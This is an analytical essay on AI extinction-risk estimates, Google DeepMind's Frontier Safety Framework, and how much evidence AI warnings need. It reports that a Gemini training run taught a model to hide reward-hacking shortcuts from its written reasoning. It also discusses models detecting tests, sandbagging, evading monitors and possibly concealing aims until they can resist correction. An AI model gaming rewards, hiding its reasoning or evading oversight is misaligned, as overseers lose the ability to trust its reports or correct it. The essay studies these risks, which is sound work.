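Some decisions don't require a p(doom). In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The calculation is the same whether the risk starts at 5% or 50%, though the size of the reduction is still a guess. But Gowers also asks whether he could look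 his young grandson in the face if he believed the risk was 30% within five years and made no great effort to reduce it. How much people should sacrifice depends on the size of the risk, which they can't judge if they are told only that it is "non-zero".

### How published numbers travel

A defender of Hassabis could reply that people would soon repeat any number he gave without its qualifications, and there is some evidence for this. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" from superhuman AI at about 50%. He added, "I'm not claiming precision" (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). The short description that TIME attached to the essay gives the 50% without that caveat. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, put the figure in its headline and the caveat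 in the text below.

Definitions can also change as other people repeat a number. When Royle cited Amodei's 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly", she explained "the future" as "our existence", which is much more specific than Amodei's own phrase.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to align AI with human intentions, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that people inside a laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm. But those outside may not be misunderstanding much. If Hubinger's best estimate is 10%, the expected loss is 800 million lives, whether he had good data or little to go on. If he had little, he has more reason to do research before acting, provided that waiting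 is not too dangerous.

Refusing to give a number doesn't prevent dramatic coverage either. In its headline about Ibrahim's answer, Fortune still wrote that she "warns the odds of AI wiping out the human race are 'not zero'".

Reporters seem to keep ranges more often than caveats. Both Axios articles and Royle's report give Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, but only one of the three includes his remark about wild guesses. A reporter can easily leave out a separate sentence about uncertainty, but dropping half of a range changes the figure. These few cases are not a systematic study, and reporters might be less likely to quote a very wide range in full. If Hassabis said "between 1% and 50%", some headline writers would surely write "as high as 50%". But anyone who read his full words would learn that he considers one in a million too low.

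## What Google DeepMind means by applying the scientific method to risk

Hassabis won't put a number on the risk of catastrophe, so he uses the scientific method to decide which dangers deserve attention. In early 2026 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published the conversation in which he and Manyika discussed using AI responsibly in science. Hassabis said this means being rigorous with tests and careful about "the claims made about the systems". He said researchers should find out what a system can do, where it fails and what risks it carries, then choose guardrails based on what they learn and study those too. He contrasted this with "a more hacker mentality of building first and asking questions later", which he thinks has its place, but not with a technology this consequential.

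### Understanding a system before releasing it

Hassabis had been making this case since at least January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT became a sensation. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), he said "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to an old Facebook motto. He compared people in the field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material" and said the rest of us are the guinea pigs.

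Hassabis's comparison is mostly about where an experiment takes place. A chemist may learn the same things about an unknown compound by handling it in a sealed cabinet or in a crowded street, but in the street other people can get hurt. Companies learn a lot by releasing a model, because millions of users find faults that a small team of testers would miss, but Hassabis would rather find the dangerous faults before release.

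In the Stanford talk published by McDowell, Hassabis described a CERN-like facility where scientists would have criticized each other's ideas and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. Chatbots ended that plan. Hassabis said that probably the only scientific surprise for him in the past 15 years was how well a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. Once that worked, AI became a commercial product that companies could improve with money and engineering, and progress began "running ahead of the understanding of it".

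He would still like to apply the same rule to consciousness. He thinks developers should build AI systems as tools and use them to study the brain until scientists have a rigorous definition of consciousness to test systems against. Society could then decide whether it wants machines that at least seem conscious.

Hassabis uses "test" to mean something with a clear result. He told Manyika that one could test for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. It is hard to think of an equally clear test for safety. One success would show that a system can derive general relativity, but a system that has never deceived anyone could still do so later.

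Hassabis also wants people to base their worries on results. At Stanford he said that regulation should adapt to "where the actual risk is", and not to a perceived risk that turns out years later to be the wrong one. This is sensible for dangers that show up in tests while they are still small, but less helpful for dangers that give no early sign or give one too late to act on.

### How Google turns the idea into procedure

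Google's Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules for finding out whether a model has become dangerous and deciding what to do if it has. Four Flynn, Helen King and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind described it as a "scientific and evidence-based approach" in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). Google DeepMind lists four versions since May 2024. The newest is version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April.

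The rules depend mainly on "critical capability levels", which are levels of ability at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. To set one, Google's staff identify the main ways a model could cause such harm, then work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. There are levels for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, manipulating people on a large scale, and automating AI research.

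In April 2026 Google added lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers loss of control. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This standard is cautious because Google has to act even without evidence that the model would undermine control.

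### One capability from start to finish

For example, a model reaches "cyber uplift level 1", the level for cyberattacks, if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Google runs tests called early warning evaluations before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. These check how close the model is to the level. Testers try to give the model the software tools and computing time that a real attacker might add, because a model tested without them could look less dangerous than it is. Google tests later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable and it believes the difference could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

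A warning that came only when the model reached the level would leave no time to prepare. Google therefore sets an "alert threshold" lower down, designed to go off if the model might reach the level before the next full assessment. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model becomes seriously useful to attackers when it can solve 70 out of 100 hacking tasks, and that models gain at most 15 tasks between assessments. The alert should then go off at

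70 − 15 = 55 tasks,

or earlier. If progress speeds up and models start gaining 30 tasks between assessments, 55 is too high and the threshold has to come down to 40. Google says it may lower its thresholds or test more often if progress makes the safety margin too small. The real thresholds need not be test scores, since they can also draw on expert opinion.

When a model sets off the alert, staff look more closely at how near it is to the level and what risk it poses, consulting outside experts if needed. They then write a response plan, which usually consists mainly of protective measures. If they find that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, they may simply move the alert threshold. That can be reasonable, because a badly chosen threshold gives false alarms, but a company that just wanted to stop the alerts would do the same. Outsiders would need to see the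 evidence for the change to know why it was made.

If the model has reached the level, Google needs to protect it in two ways. The first is to prevent theft, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards. For cyber uplift level 1, Google recommends defenses against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It accepts that governments might also want to steal such a model, but thinks the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, partly because AI can also help defend against attacks.

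The second is to stop customers from misusing the model. Google may train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts, verify who its users are and pay people who find weaknesses. Testers then try to get past these safeguards. Staff write a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. What Google calls "the appropriate governance function" has to agree before the model is released. Afterwards, Google keeps watching for incidents and may revise the case.

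None of this requires Google to stop developing the model. For cyberattacks, Google needs safeguards against misuse only before it releases the model externally, so it can keep using the model and training its successor in the meantime. For AI research and loss of control, the rules also cover internal uses that Google considers high-risk. This difference makes sense, because outsiders can't misuse a model they have no access to, but a model can escape oversight even when only Google is using it.

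### The assumptions behind the tests

An alert threshold is only useful if abilities grow gradually, and Google DeepMind's researchers say openly that they are assuming this. In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the long safety paper in which the company said how it defines AGI and severe harm. It runs to 145 pages, according to *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary that praises Google for sharing a plan at all. Shah and colleagues base their approach on five assumptions:

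| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI in broadly the way they do now. | Safety methods designed for today's models may not work on their successors. |
| AI will not stop improving when it reaches the human level. | Much of the work on supervising superhuman systems will have been unnecessary. |
| Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and it could be by 2030. | If it is certainly far off, researchers could have done slower and more basic work first. |
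| AI that automates research could speed up its own improvement. | People will have more time to react than the plan allows for. |
| Abilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow smoothly. | A dangerous ability may appear without setting off an alert first. |

Some of these assumptions are much worse to get wrong than others. If AI stops at the human level, arrives late or never speeds up its own progress, Google DeepMind will have wasted money on preparations it didn't need, but nobody will be less safe. A change in developers' methods or a sudden jump in AI's abilities would seriously weaken the plan.

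A change in AI methods could remove evidence that safety teams now depend on. If a new kind of model reasoned in numbers that nobody could interpret instead of in words, overseers would lose one of their main ways of noticing problems, even if the new model were no more dangerous.

In the invented example, if one model solves 35 hacking tasks and the next jumps to 80, no version in between will have set off the alert at 55. Google should still discover the problem, because it assesses new frontier models before release. But it would have no safeguards ready, a thief could already be trying to steal the model, and the company would be under pressure to ship a product it had just finished.

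Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress will be roughly smooth relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, but not necessarily from month to month. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, a year's worth of effort could be done in a month, and abilities could improve much faster without contradicting the assumption. A company that tested every three months would then be testing far too rarely.

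Google's critical level for the acceleration of AI research has a related weakness. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past, so the acceleration must already have happened. The alert is supposed to come earlier, but someone has to recognise the first signs of acceleration while they are still hard to tell from an ordinary good year of progress.

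Researchers can at least keep checking the assumption that progress is gradual. Before testing a new model, they could predict its scores from the computing power and effort that went into it, then compare the predictions with the results. A series of accurate predictions would make the assumption more credible, although it couldn't rule out a sudden jump in the next model. Hassabis's version of the scientific method works well here because each new model is another test of a stated hypothesis.

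### What Google found in Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced Google's new frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defense on 30 September. Two weeks later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described how the company had tested the model. The report covers each danger for which Google has critical levels, and includes testing by outsiders. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Parts of the process were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

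*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game the way it was graded.

The sabotage result is reassuring, but passing every test doesn't show that a model's failure rate is zero. If a model goes through *n* independent tests without failing, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people then ran the model a million times in similar situations, that rate would mean about 3,000 acts of sabotage.

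That calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Unlike a chemical compound, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly so that it seems less capable. Google looked for both test awareness and deliberate underperformance when it assessed whether Argon could help someone make weapons. If a model can reliably tell tests from real use, running more of the same tests won't solve this problem.

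The more surprising finding came from a training run that went wrong. AI models often learn by trial and error, with a grader that rewards good answers. Sometimes a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognises the grader's test questions and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google had meant to penalise reward hacking, but in this run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

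By the end, open discussion of shortcuts had fallen by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes a more detailed passage from Google's safety report (Cheng, 2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, features of the model's answers that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

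It is worth working out what these figures imply together. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning, and that a 26% increase in the signs of shortcuts means 26% more shortcuts. Then:

- At the beginning, it took about 11 shortcuts silently and mentioned the other 89.
- At the end, it took 126 shortcuts, about 46 of them silently, and mentioned the other 80.

Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Use of the vocabulary fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model kept mentioning shortcuts but used fewer or milder words. Using the vocabulary to measure the behaviour would therefore have given the wrong size and direction of change.

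Penalising a model for shortcuts that appear in its reasoning could train it to leave them out of its reasoning. Suppose an honest attempt earns the full reward of 1 point 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. A shortcut always earns the point, but the model loses 0.8 if the grader sees the shortcut in its reasoning, leaving 0.2. If the reasoning doesn't mention the shortcut, the model keeps the full point. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so it favours the unmentioned shortcut even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

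Google also had a comparable run that served as a rough control. The grader in that run could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, because otherwise mentions would probably have declined in both runs. But this is only one pair of small runs, and researchers analysed at least the first after the fact, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

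In safety testing, a model's account of itself is useful evidence only as long as nobody has trained it to give a more favorable one. Similarly, a hospital that punished nurses for reporting mistakes would soon receive fewer reports, but its patients would not necessarily be safer. Google cites the finding to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The finding also helps explain why Shah and Dragan were so worried about the decline in legible reasoning at OpenAI.

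Google noticed the problem because it could look for signs of shortcuts in the answers and compare them with the reasoning. More serious kinds of misbehaviour may leave no such signs. If a model were secretly planning to resist correction, its answers might not reveal this until it acted, and its reasoning would be the only early evidence. Pressure on the reasoning would do the most damage in these cases.

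Cheng also points out that even a company that runs every available test before a release will miss dangers that nobody has learned to test for. As of autumn 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was better than any other model at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. A model with that ability could in principle keep a plan out of its written reasoning, although Cheng gives no evidence that this one did.

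### Whether the tests decide anything

The strongest objection to Google's approach starts from Hassabis's own description of the competition between companies. At Stanford, he compared that race to a prisoners' dilemma and called it "pretty life or death" for the companies in it. If the race sets the release dates, even excellent tests may change nothing. A scientist can normally wait for the result of an experiment, but a company in this position has a strong incentive to find that the result is good enough.

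Google acknowledges that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants precautions to balance safety with innovation. Its own staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the framework's new version an improvement but finds its governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

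The rules also let Google consider what other public models can do when it judges whether a model could be misused. Google reasons that if a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, releasing its own probably adds little risk. This is partly right, because a criminal who already has one such model gains little from a second. But the rival can make the same argument about Google's model when it prepares its next release. Each company could then truthfully report that it had added very little danger, while the total became unacceptable.

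Google defends itself by arguing that holding back alone may do nothing but send customers elsewhere. The Framework says that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. This is an honest admission and a good argument for common rules, but it also means that Google doesn't promise to meet the standard it recommends if other companies don't.

Google does not list rivals' models among the factors it considers when deciding whether to release a model that has reached its critical levels for AI research. This seems right because every additional system that nobody can control is a new danger, whereas a criminal who already has one hacking tool may have no use for a second.

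The best evidence against the objection would be a case in which a bad result delayed a model or changed its release, and Argon comes closest. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first gave the model to a select group of trusted cyber defenders, who could use it without the usual guardrails through what Google calls the Fairwind Program. The model had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world. The wider release followed on 13 October, so defenders had about two weeks' head start to find and repair weaknesses.

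A company whose tests had shown that a model was very good at hacking would probably release it in this order. But so might a company that wanted security teams as customers, or one that needed two more weeks to finish its safeguards. Argon shows that Google will stage a release when the model has dangerous uses, but not that a test result led Google to do so, or that Google would accept a delay of months.

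Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published the model's safety document weeks after releasing the model. Google may well have done the tests before the release and been slow to write them up, but a report published afterward can't show readers that the results influenced the release.

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drug trials, because a company that had paid for a trial could search the data afterwards for a favourable interpretation. Researchers now usually register in advance what they will measure and what they will count as success. Google could similarly publish, before it tests a model, which results would make it postpone the release and for how long. An outside evaluator could keep the dangerous details of the tests confidential. If a model then failed and Google postponed its release, the company would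 have much better evidence than it has now that test results can change its release schedule.

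## How much evidence a warning of catastrophe needs

Google's tests produce evidence about particular models, but someone still has to decide how much evidence justifies a public warning. Most people would agree that warnings should match the evidence. They could mean any of three rules by that:

- The proof rule: assert only what researchers have established.
- The proportion rule: express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and no more.
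- The cost rule: warn whenever silence has a higher expected cost than a false alarm.

An engineer thinks a dam has a 5% chance of failing this winter. Under the proof rule, she keeps quiet because she can't show that it will fail. Under the proportion rule, she says "about 5%" if someone asks. Under the cost rule, she phones the town below the dam without being asked. She can follow the last two rules together, using the cost rule to decide whether to speak and the proportion rule to decide what to say.

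Hassabis can't be following the proof rule. According to OODA Loop, he told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world must act immediately on dangers including an existential threat from superintelligent systems. No such system existed at the time. His July 2026 essay calls for "urgent action" on risks that "might arise".

His views on how to talk about AI risk mostly fit the proportion rule. He objects to numbers that sound too precise and to colleagues who sound too sure. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described risks "that we know are there, but we can't quite quantify", and said that defining and addressing them probably needed ten times more effort.

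Hassabis is closer to the cost rule when he discusses what to do. He justifies cautious optimism by both the uncertainty and the size of the stakes, and the stakes would be irrelevant if only the strength of the evidence mattered. He also seems to want more evidence for more disruptive measures. He proposes to start testing frontier models now, but he told WIRED that "today's AI systems" did not warrant a pause, according to Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*. The essay leaves a slowdown for later, "if the seriousness of the situation demands".

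When a warning leaves out how confident the speaker is, other people will supply that confidence themselves. This happened to the extinction statement that Hassabis signed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", preceded by the words "Top AI Scientists Warn". That sounds like a claim about how large the risk is, which the signatories had not made.

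### Inductive risk

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the stakes should affect how much evidence a scientist demands. Rudner (1953) makes the classic case that they should in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

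Rudner compares two factory inspections, one testing the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison and the other that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. An inspector should want much more evidence before accepting the hypothesis about the drug. Statisticians often use a 5% significance level, which Rudner explains as a willingness to be wrong one time in twenty. That error rate is tolerable for the buckles but too high for the drug.

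Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Suppose a laboratory's wrongly concluding that an AI model will stay under human control would probably lead to deaths, while wrongly concluding that the model is dangerous would probably delay a product by six months. The laboratory should then demand much stronger evidence of safety than of danger. An official who says "there isn't enough evidence of catastrophe to act" is also judging which mistake is worse, perhaps without noticing.

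The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 and in a 2009 book. In one of her examples, from research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Researchers had to classify the borderline slides before they could calculate a cancer rate, and a mistake in either direction had consequences for public health or for industry. Google's staff face similar choices when they decide whether an odd answer from a model counts as an attempt to get around its monitors.

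Douglas thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not replace evidence. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can reasonably issue a warning on weak evidence, but the importance of the warning doesn't justify describing the evidence as strong.

Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do, because one finding can inform many decisions with different stakes. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough to try on animals but not safe enough to give to children. Isaac Levi also objected to Rudner. He distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and thought only the second had to take into account the practical consequences of a mistake.

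Rudner had anticipated something like Jeffrey's reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so the same problem arises. This answer seems unconvincing, because a person can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. Douglas's slides pose a more serious problem for Jeffrey, because the scientists had to make consequential choices before they had a probability to report. Still, reporting probabilities leaves much more of the decision to the public than announcing a verdict does.

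But Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the scientist reports a probability, or at least a range. Hassabis reports neither, yet he announces a decision when he calls cautious optimism "the only rational, sensible approach" on the podcast. He therefore can't defend his restraint by saying that he supplies the science and leaves the decision to others. A listener who would tolerate less risk than he does can't tell whether to disagree with him.

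### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple model shows what a decision-maker would do with the missing number. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs *L*. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the precaution saves *p* × *L* on average. It is worth buying when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*.

If the precaution costs $50 billion and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the threshold for acting is $50 billion / $10 trillion, or 0.5%. A government that puts the risk at 1% should act, even though it thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely.

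Real precautions often fail. If this one works only half the time, it saves half as much on average, and the threshold doubles to 1%. Precautions can also delay benefits. If a slower release of AI would put off new medicines and other gains worth $150 billion, the full cost is $200 billion. The thresholds are then:

| | Always works | Works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $50 billion | 0.5% | 1% |
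| Also delays $150 billion of benefits | 2% | 4% |

Two officials who both put the risk at 1.5% could therefore disagree about whether to act, without either ignoring the evidence, because only one of them counts the delayed medicines. In much of the public argument about AI, people may be accusing each other of misjudging the danger when they actually disagree about whether a precaution would work or what would be lost by taking it.

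Extinction changes the calculation because the loss is so large. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, then *L* is $80,000 trillion. Even the precaution in the bottom right of the table would be worth buying if the risk were above one in 200,000.

But anyone can invent a story in which some technology ends the world, and a government could not spend $200 billion on every story it can't show to be less likely than one in 200,000. So anyone applying the cost rule still needs some evidence that this particular danger is more likely than the invented ones.

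A precaution can also create its own danger. Suppose a national pause would halve a 2% risk of catastrophe, but would add 1.5 percentage points to the chance that a less careful foreign developer builds the technology first and causes the same catastrophe. The total risk would rise from 2% to 2.5%, and the pause would be a mistake however many lives were at stake. Amodei's point at Davos about rivals abroad is this kind of objection. When the possible loss is this large, the financial cost of a precaution matters much less than whether it lowers the risk.

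The same reasoning applies to a warning, which is a kind of precaution. Warnings usually have much smaller downsides than bans, so issuing one should usually require less evidence than stopping development. The main downside of a false alarm is that people may not listen next time. Speakers can reduce that risk by stating their confidence. For example, someone who says that AI will kill everyone by 2030 will be wrong if it doesn't, but someone who puts the chance at 5% already expects that it probably won't.

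### The evidence dilemma

These calculations assume that a government decides once, with whatever evidence it has. In practice it can also wait and learn more. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do nothing or cause harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

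How long to wait depends on how soon the danger could arrive. Take the $50 billion precaution that always works, and suppose there is a 2% chance that the danger is real. A year of research would settle the matter. Let *q* be the chance that the catastrophe happens during that year. Acting now costs $50 billion. Waiting has an expected cost, in billions of dollars, of

10,000 × *q* + 50 × (0.02 − *q*).

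The first part is the loss if the catastrophe happens during the research, and the second is the cost of buying the precaution afterwards if the danger proves real. Waiting costs less when *q* is below about 0.5%. The government should therefore do the research first if most of the 2% risk lies several years away, but act at once if most of it falls within the coming year.

The example makes a stronger case for waiting by assuming that the research will succeed. If a year of study probably wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, the government would run the same risk by waiting, with little benefit.

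Bengio and colleagues find much better evidence for some dangers than for others. Researchers have robust evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways.

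Companies have already acted without conclusive evidence. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though none had shown that a model would do so. Doubt was enough to justify the safeguards because the burden of adding them was small compared with the harm an engineered epidemic would cause.

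### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for AI policy based on science and evidence, and argued that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also called for evidence that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. He said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

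Bommasani's group has good reason to want policymakers to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. If a would-be poisoner learns nothing from a chatbot that he couldn't find in a library, restricting the chatbot prevents no poisonings. In the earlier model, the precaution never works, so no probability of poisoning would justify it. Good evidence about how a harm happens can also point to a better remedy, such as checks on the companies that sell dangerous materials.

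Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting a high standard of evidence can itself prevent people from meeting it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish, so a government that waits for evidence may wait a long time. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sent aggressive and threatening messages to some users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could learn little from the incident.

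Even honest researchers study some harms more than others because some are easier to measure, and they tend to have better evidence about harms that have happened before. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes, like a model's clean test record, are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failure per flight would still complete nine flights in a row about 5% of the time.

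Casper and colleagues argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also point out that five of the 17 authors in Bommasani's group had ties to companies that the article did not list, including a vice president at Meta. A note added later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the companies. These ties are a good reason to read the article more carefully, but they don't refute it. Researchers who make their living studying AI catastrophe also have interests that might bias them, and Casper and colleagues say much less about that.

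Its most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents, get outside risk assessments or write down how they would shut a system down. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

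The earlier threshold supports process rules. A reporting requirement is a small burden, so it is worth having even if the danger is fairly unlikely. A ban on training larger models is a much greater burden and needs a stronger case. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration "practically negligible" beside the risks. That may be true of registration, but a full outside assessment before each release takes time and skilled people. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, and by their count the United States had fully adopted one by February 2025, a government institute for AI.

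The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group also called in 2024 for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complained that it gave regulators no particular role. By 2025 the group was recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. The two camps still disagree, mostly about how to treat expensive measures when good evidence might not arrive in time.

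Hassabis is somewhere between them. The testing he proposes would produce evidence, and he told Axios it was time for a more "systematic" approach. But laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily, and the tests would become compulsory only after they had proved effective. Casper and colleagues would want at least the reporting to be compulsory from the start, since a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer.

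### Dangers that give warning and dangers that may not

Whether it is safe to wait for evidence depends on the kind of evidence a danger would produce. AI-assisted hacking should produce plenty, because criminals are likely to carry out many small attacks before anyone manages a catastrophic one. Investigators can count the small attacks, measure the damage and see whether it is growing. Hassabis calls the cyberattacks of 2026 "warning shots", which makes sense for a danger of this kind.

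If an AI system concealed its aims and behaved well until it could resist correction, the first clear evidence of the danger could be the loss of control itself. Rudner mentioned a similar case from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to consider whether the first atomic explosion might start a chain reaction that nobody could stop. He wondered how high a probability of safety they had demanded, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question. The scientists couldn't find out by setting off a bomb, so they calculated the answer from the physics they knew. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a system will stay under control.

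The same clean record should therefore reassure people much more in one case than in the other. Suppose someone begins with a 10% belief in each danger, and that neither has yet caused any incident. If the hacking danger were real, there would be a 90% chance of seeing smaller attacks by now. If the deceptive system were real, there would be only a 5% chance of catching it early. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, the person's belief should change as follows:

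- Hacking: (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = about 1%.
- Deceptive system: (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) = about 9.5%.

These figures are invented, and 1% is too low for hacking because there have already been many AI-assisted attacks. But they show why "we have seen no evidence of catastrophe" can be a strong argument about one danger and a very weak one about another. Some of the politicians who opposed SB 1047 wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. If a danger would give no early sign, we would expect little such evidence whether or not the danger was real.

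Challenger is a less clear example than Casper and colleagues suggest, because engineers had raised concerns before its last flight. People discounted those warnings because the earlier missions had gone well. So even when there are warning signs, people will be unprepared if they have not decided beforehand which signs would make them stop.

There is some indirect evidence about loss of control, such as how a model behaves in tests that give it opportunities to misbehave. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This finding is slight evidence for the danger and a reason to trust good test results less.

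Hassabis's public warnings handle the lack of direct evidence reasonably well, since he spoke about losing control of AI years before anyone could point to a serious case, but his position on slowing down does not. He said that today's systems don't warrant a pause, but the purpose of a pause would be to prevent future ones. By the time a system plainly warranted a pause, it might be too late to agree on one. He would need to say which indirect signs would be enough to justify a slowdown, such as a model hiding its reasoning from its overseers or sabotaging a test, and his essay doesn't name any.

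## The comparison with climate change and the IPCC

In October 2023, as Britain prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit, Hassabis told the Guardian that AI's dangers deserved to be treated as seriously as climate change, according to a report on Slashdot. He sees climate change as a danger that people recognised long before they acted on it. He thought oversight should "start with something like the IPCC", the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, and later add bodies modelled on CERN and the IAEA. International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* notes that Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and Mustafa Suleyman had recently called for an IPCC for AI.

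Hassabis was making two separate claims. The first is that governments should act on AI now and not repeat the delay over climate change. The second is that they should begin by getting scientists to agree on what the evidence shows. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone who expects no dangerous AI for fifty years might still welcome an IPCC for AI, while someone who expects it in three might agree that action is urgent but think such a body far too slow.

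The claims also fit together badly. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, so they already had the kind of body Hassabis recommends during most of the period when he says they were too slow. The delay might have been longer without it, but governments can evidently share a good account of a danger and still fail to deal with it. Hassabis did say that a body like the IPCC would only be a start, and that none of the existing models was "directly applicable" to AI.

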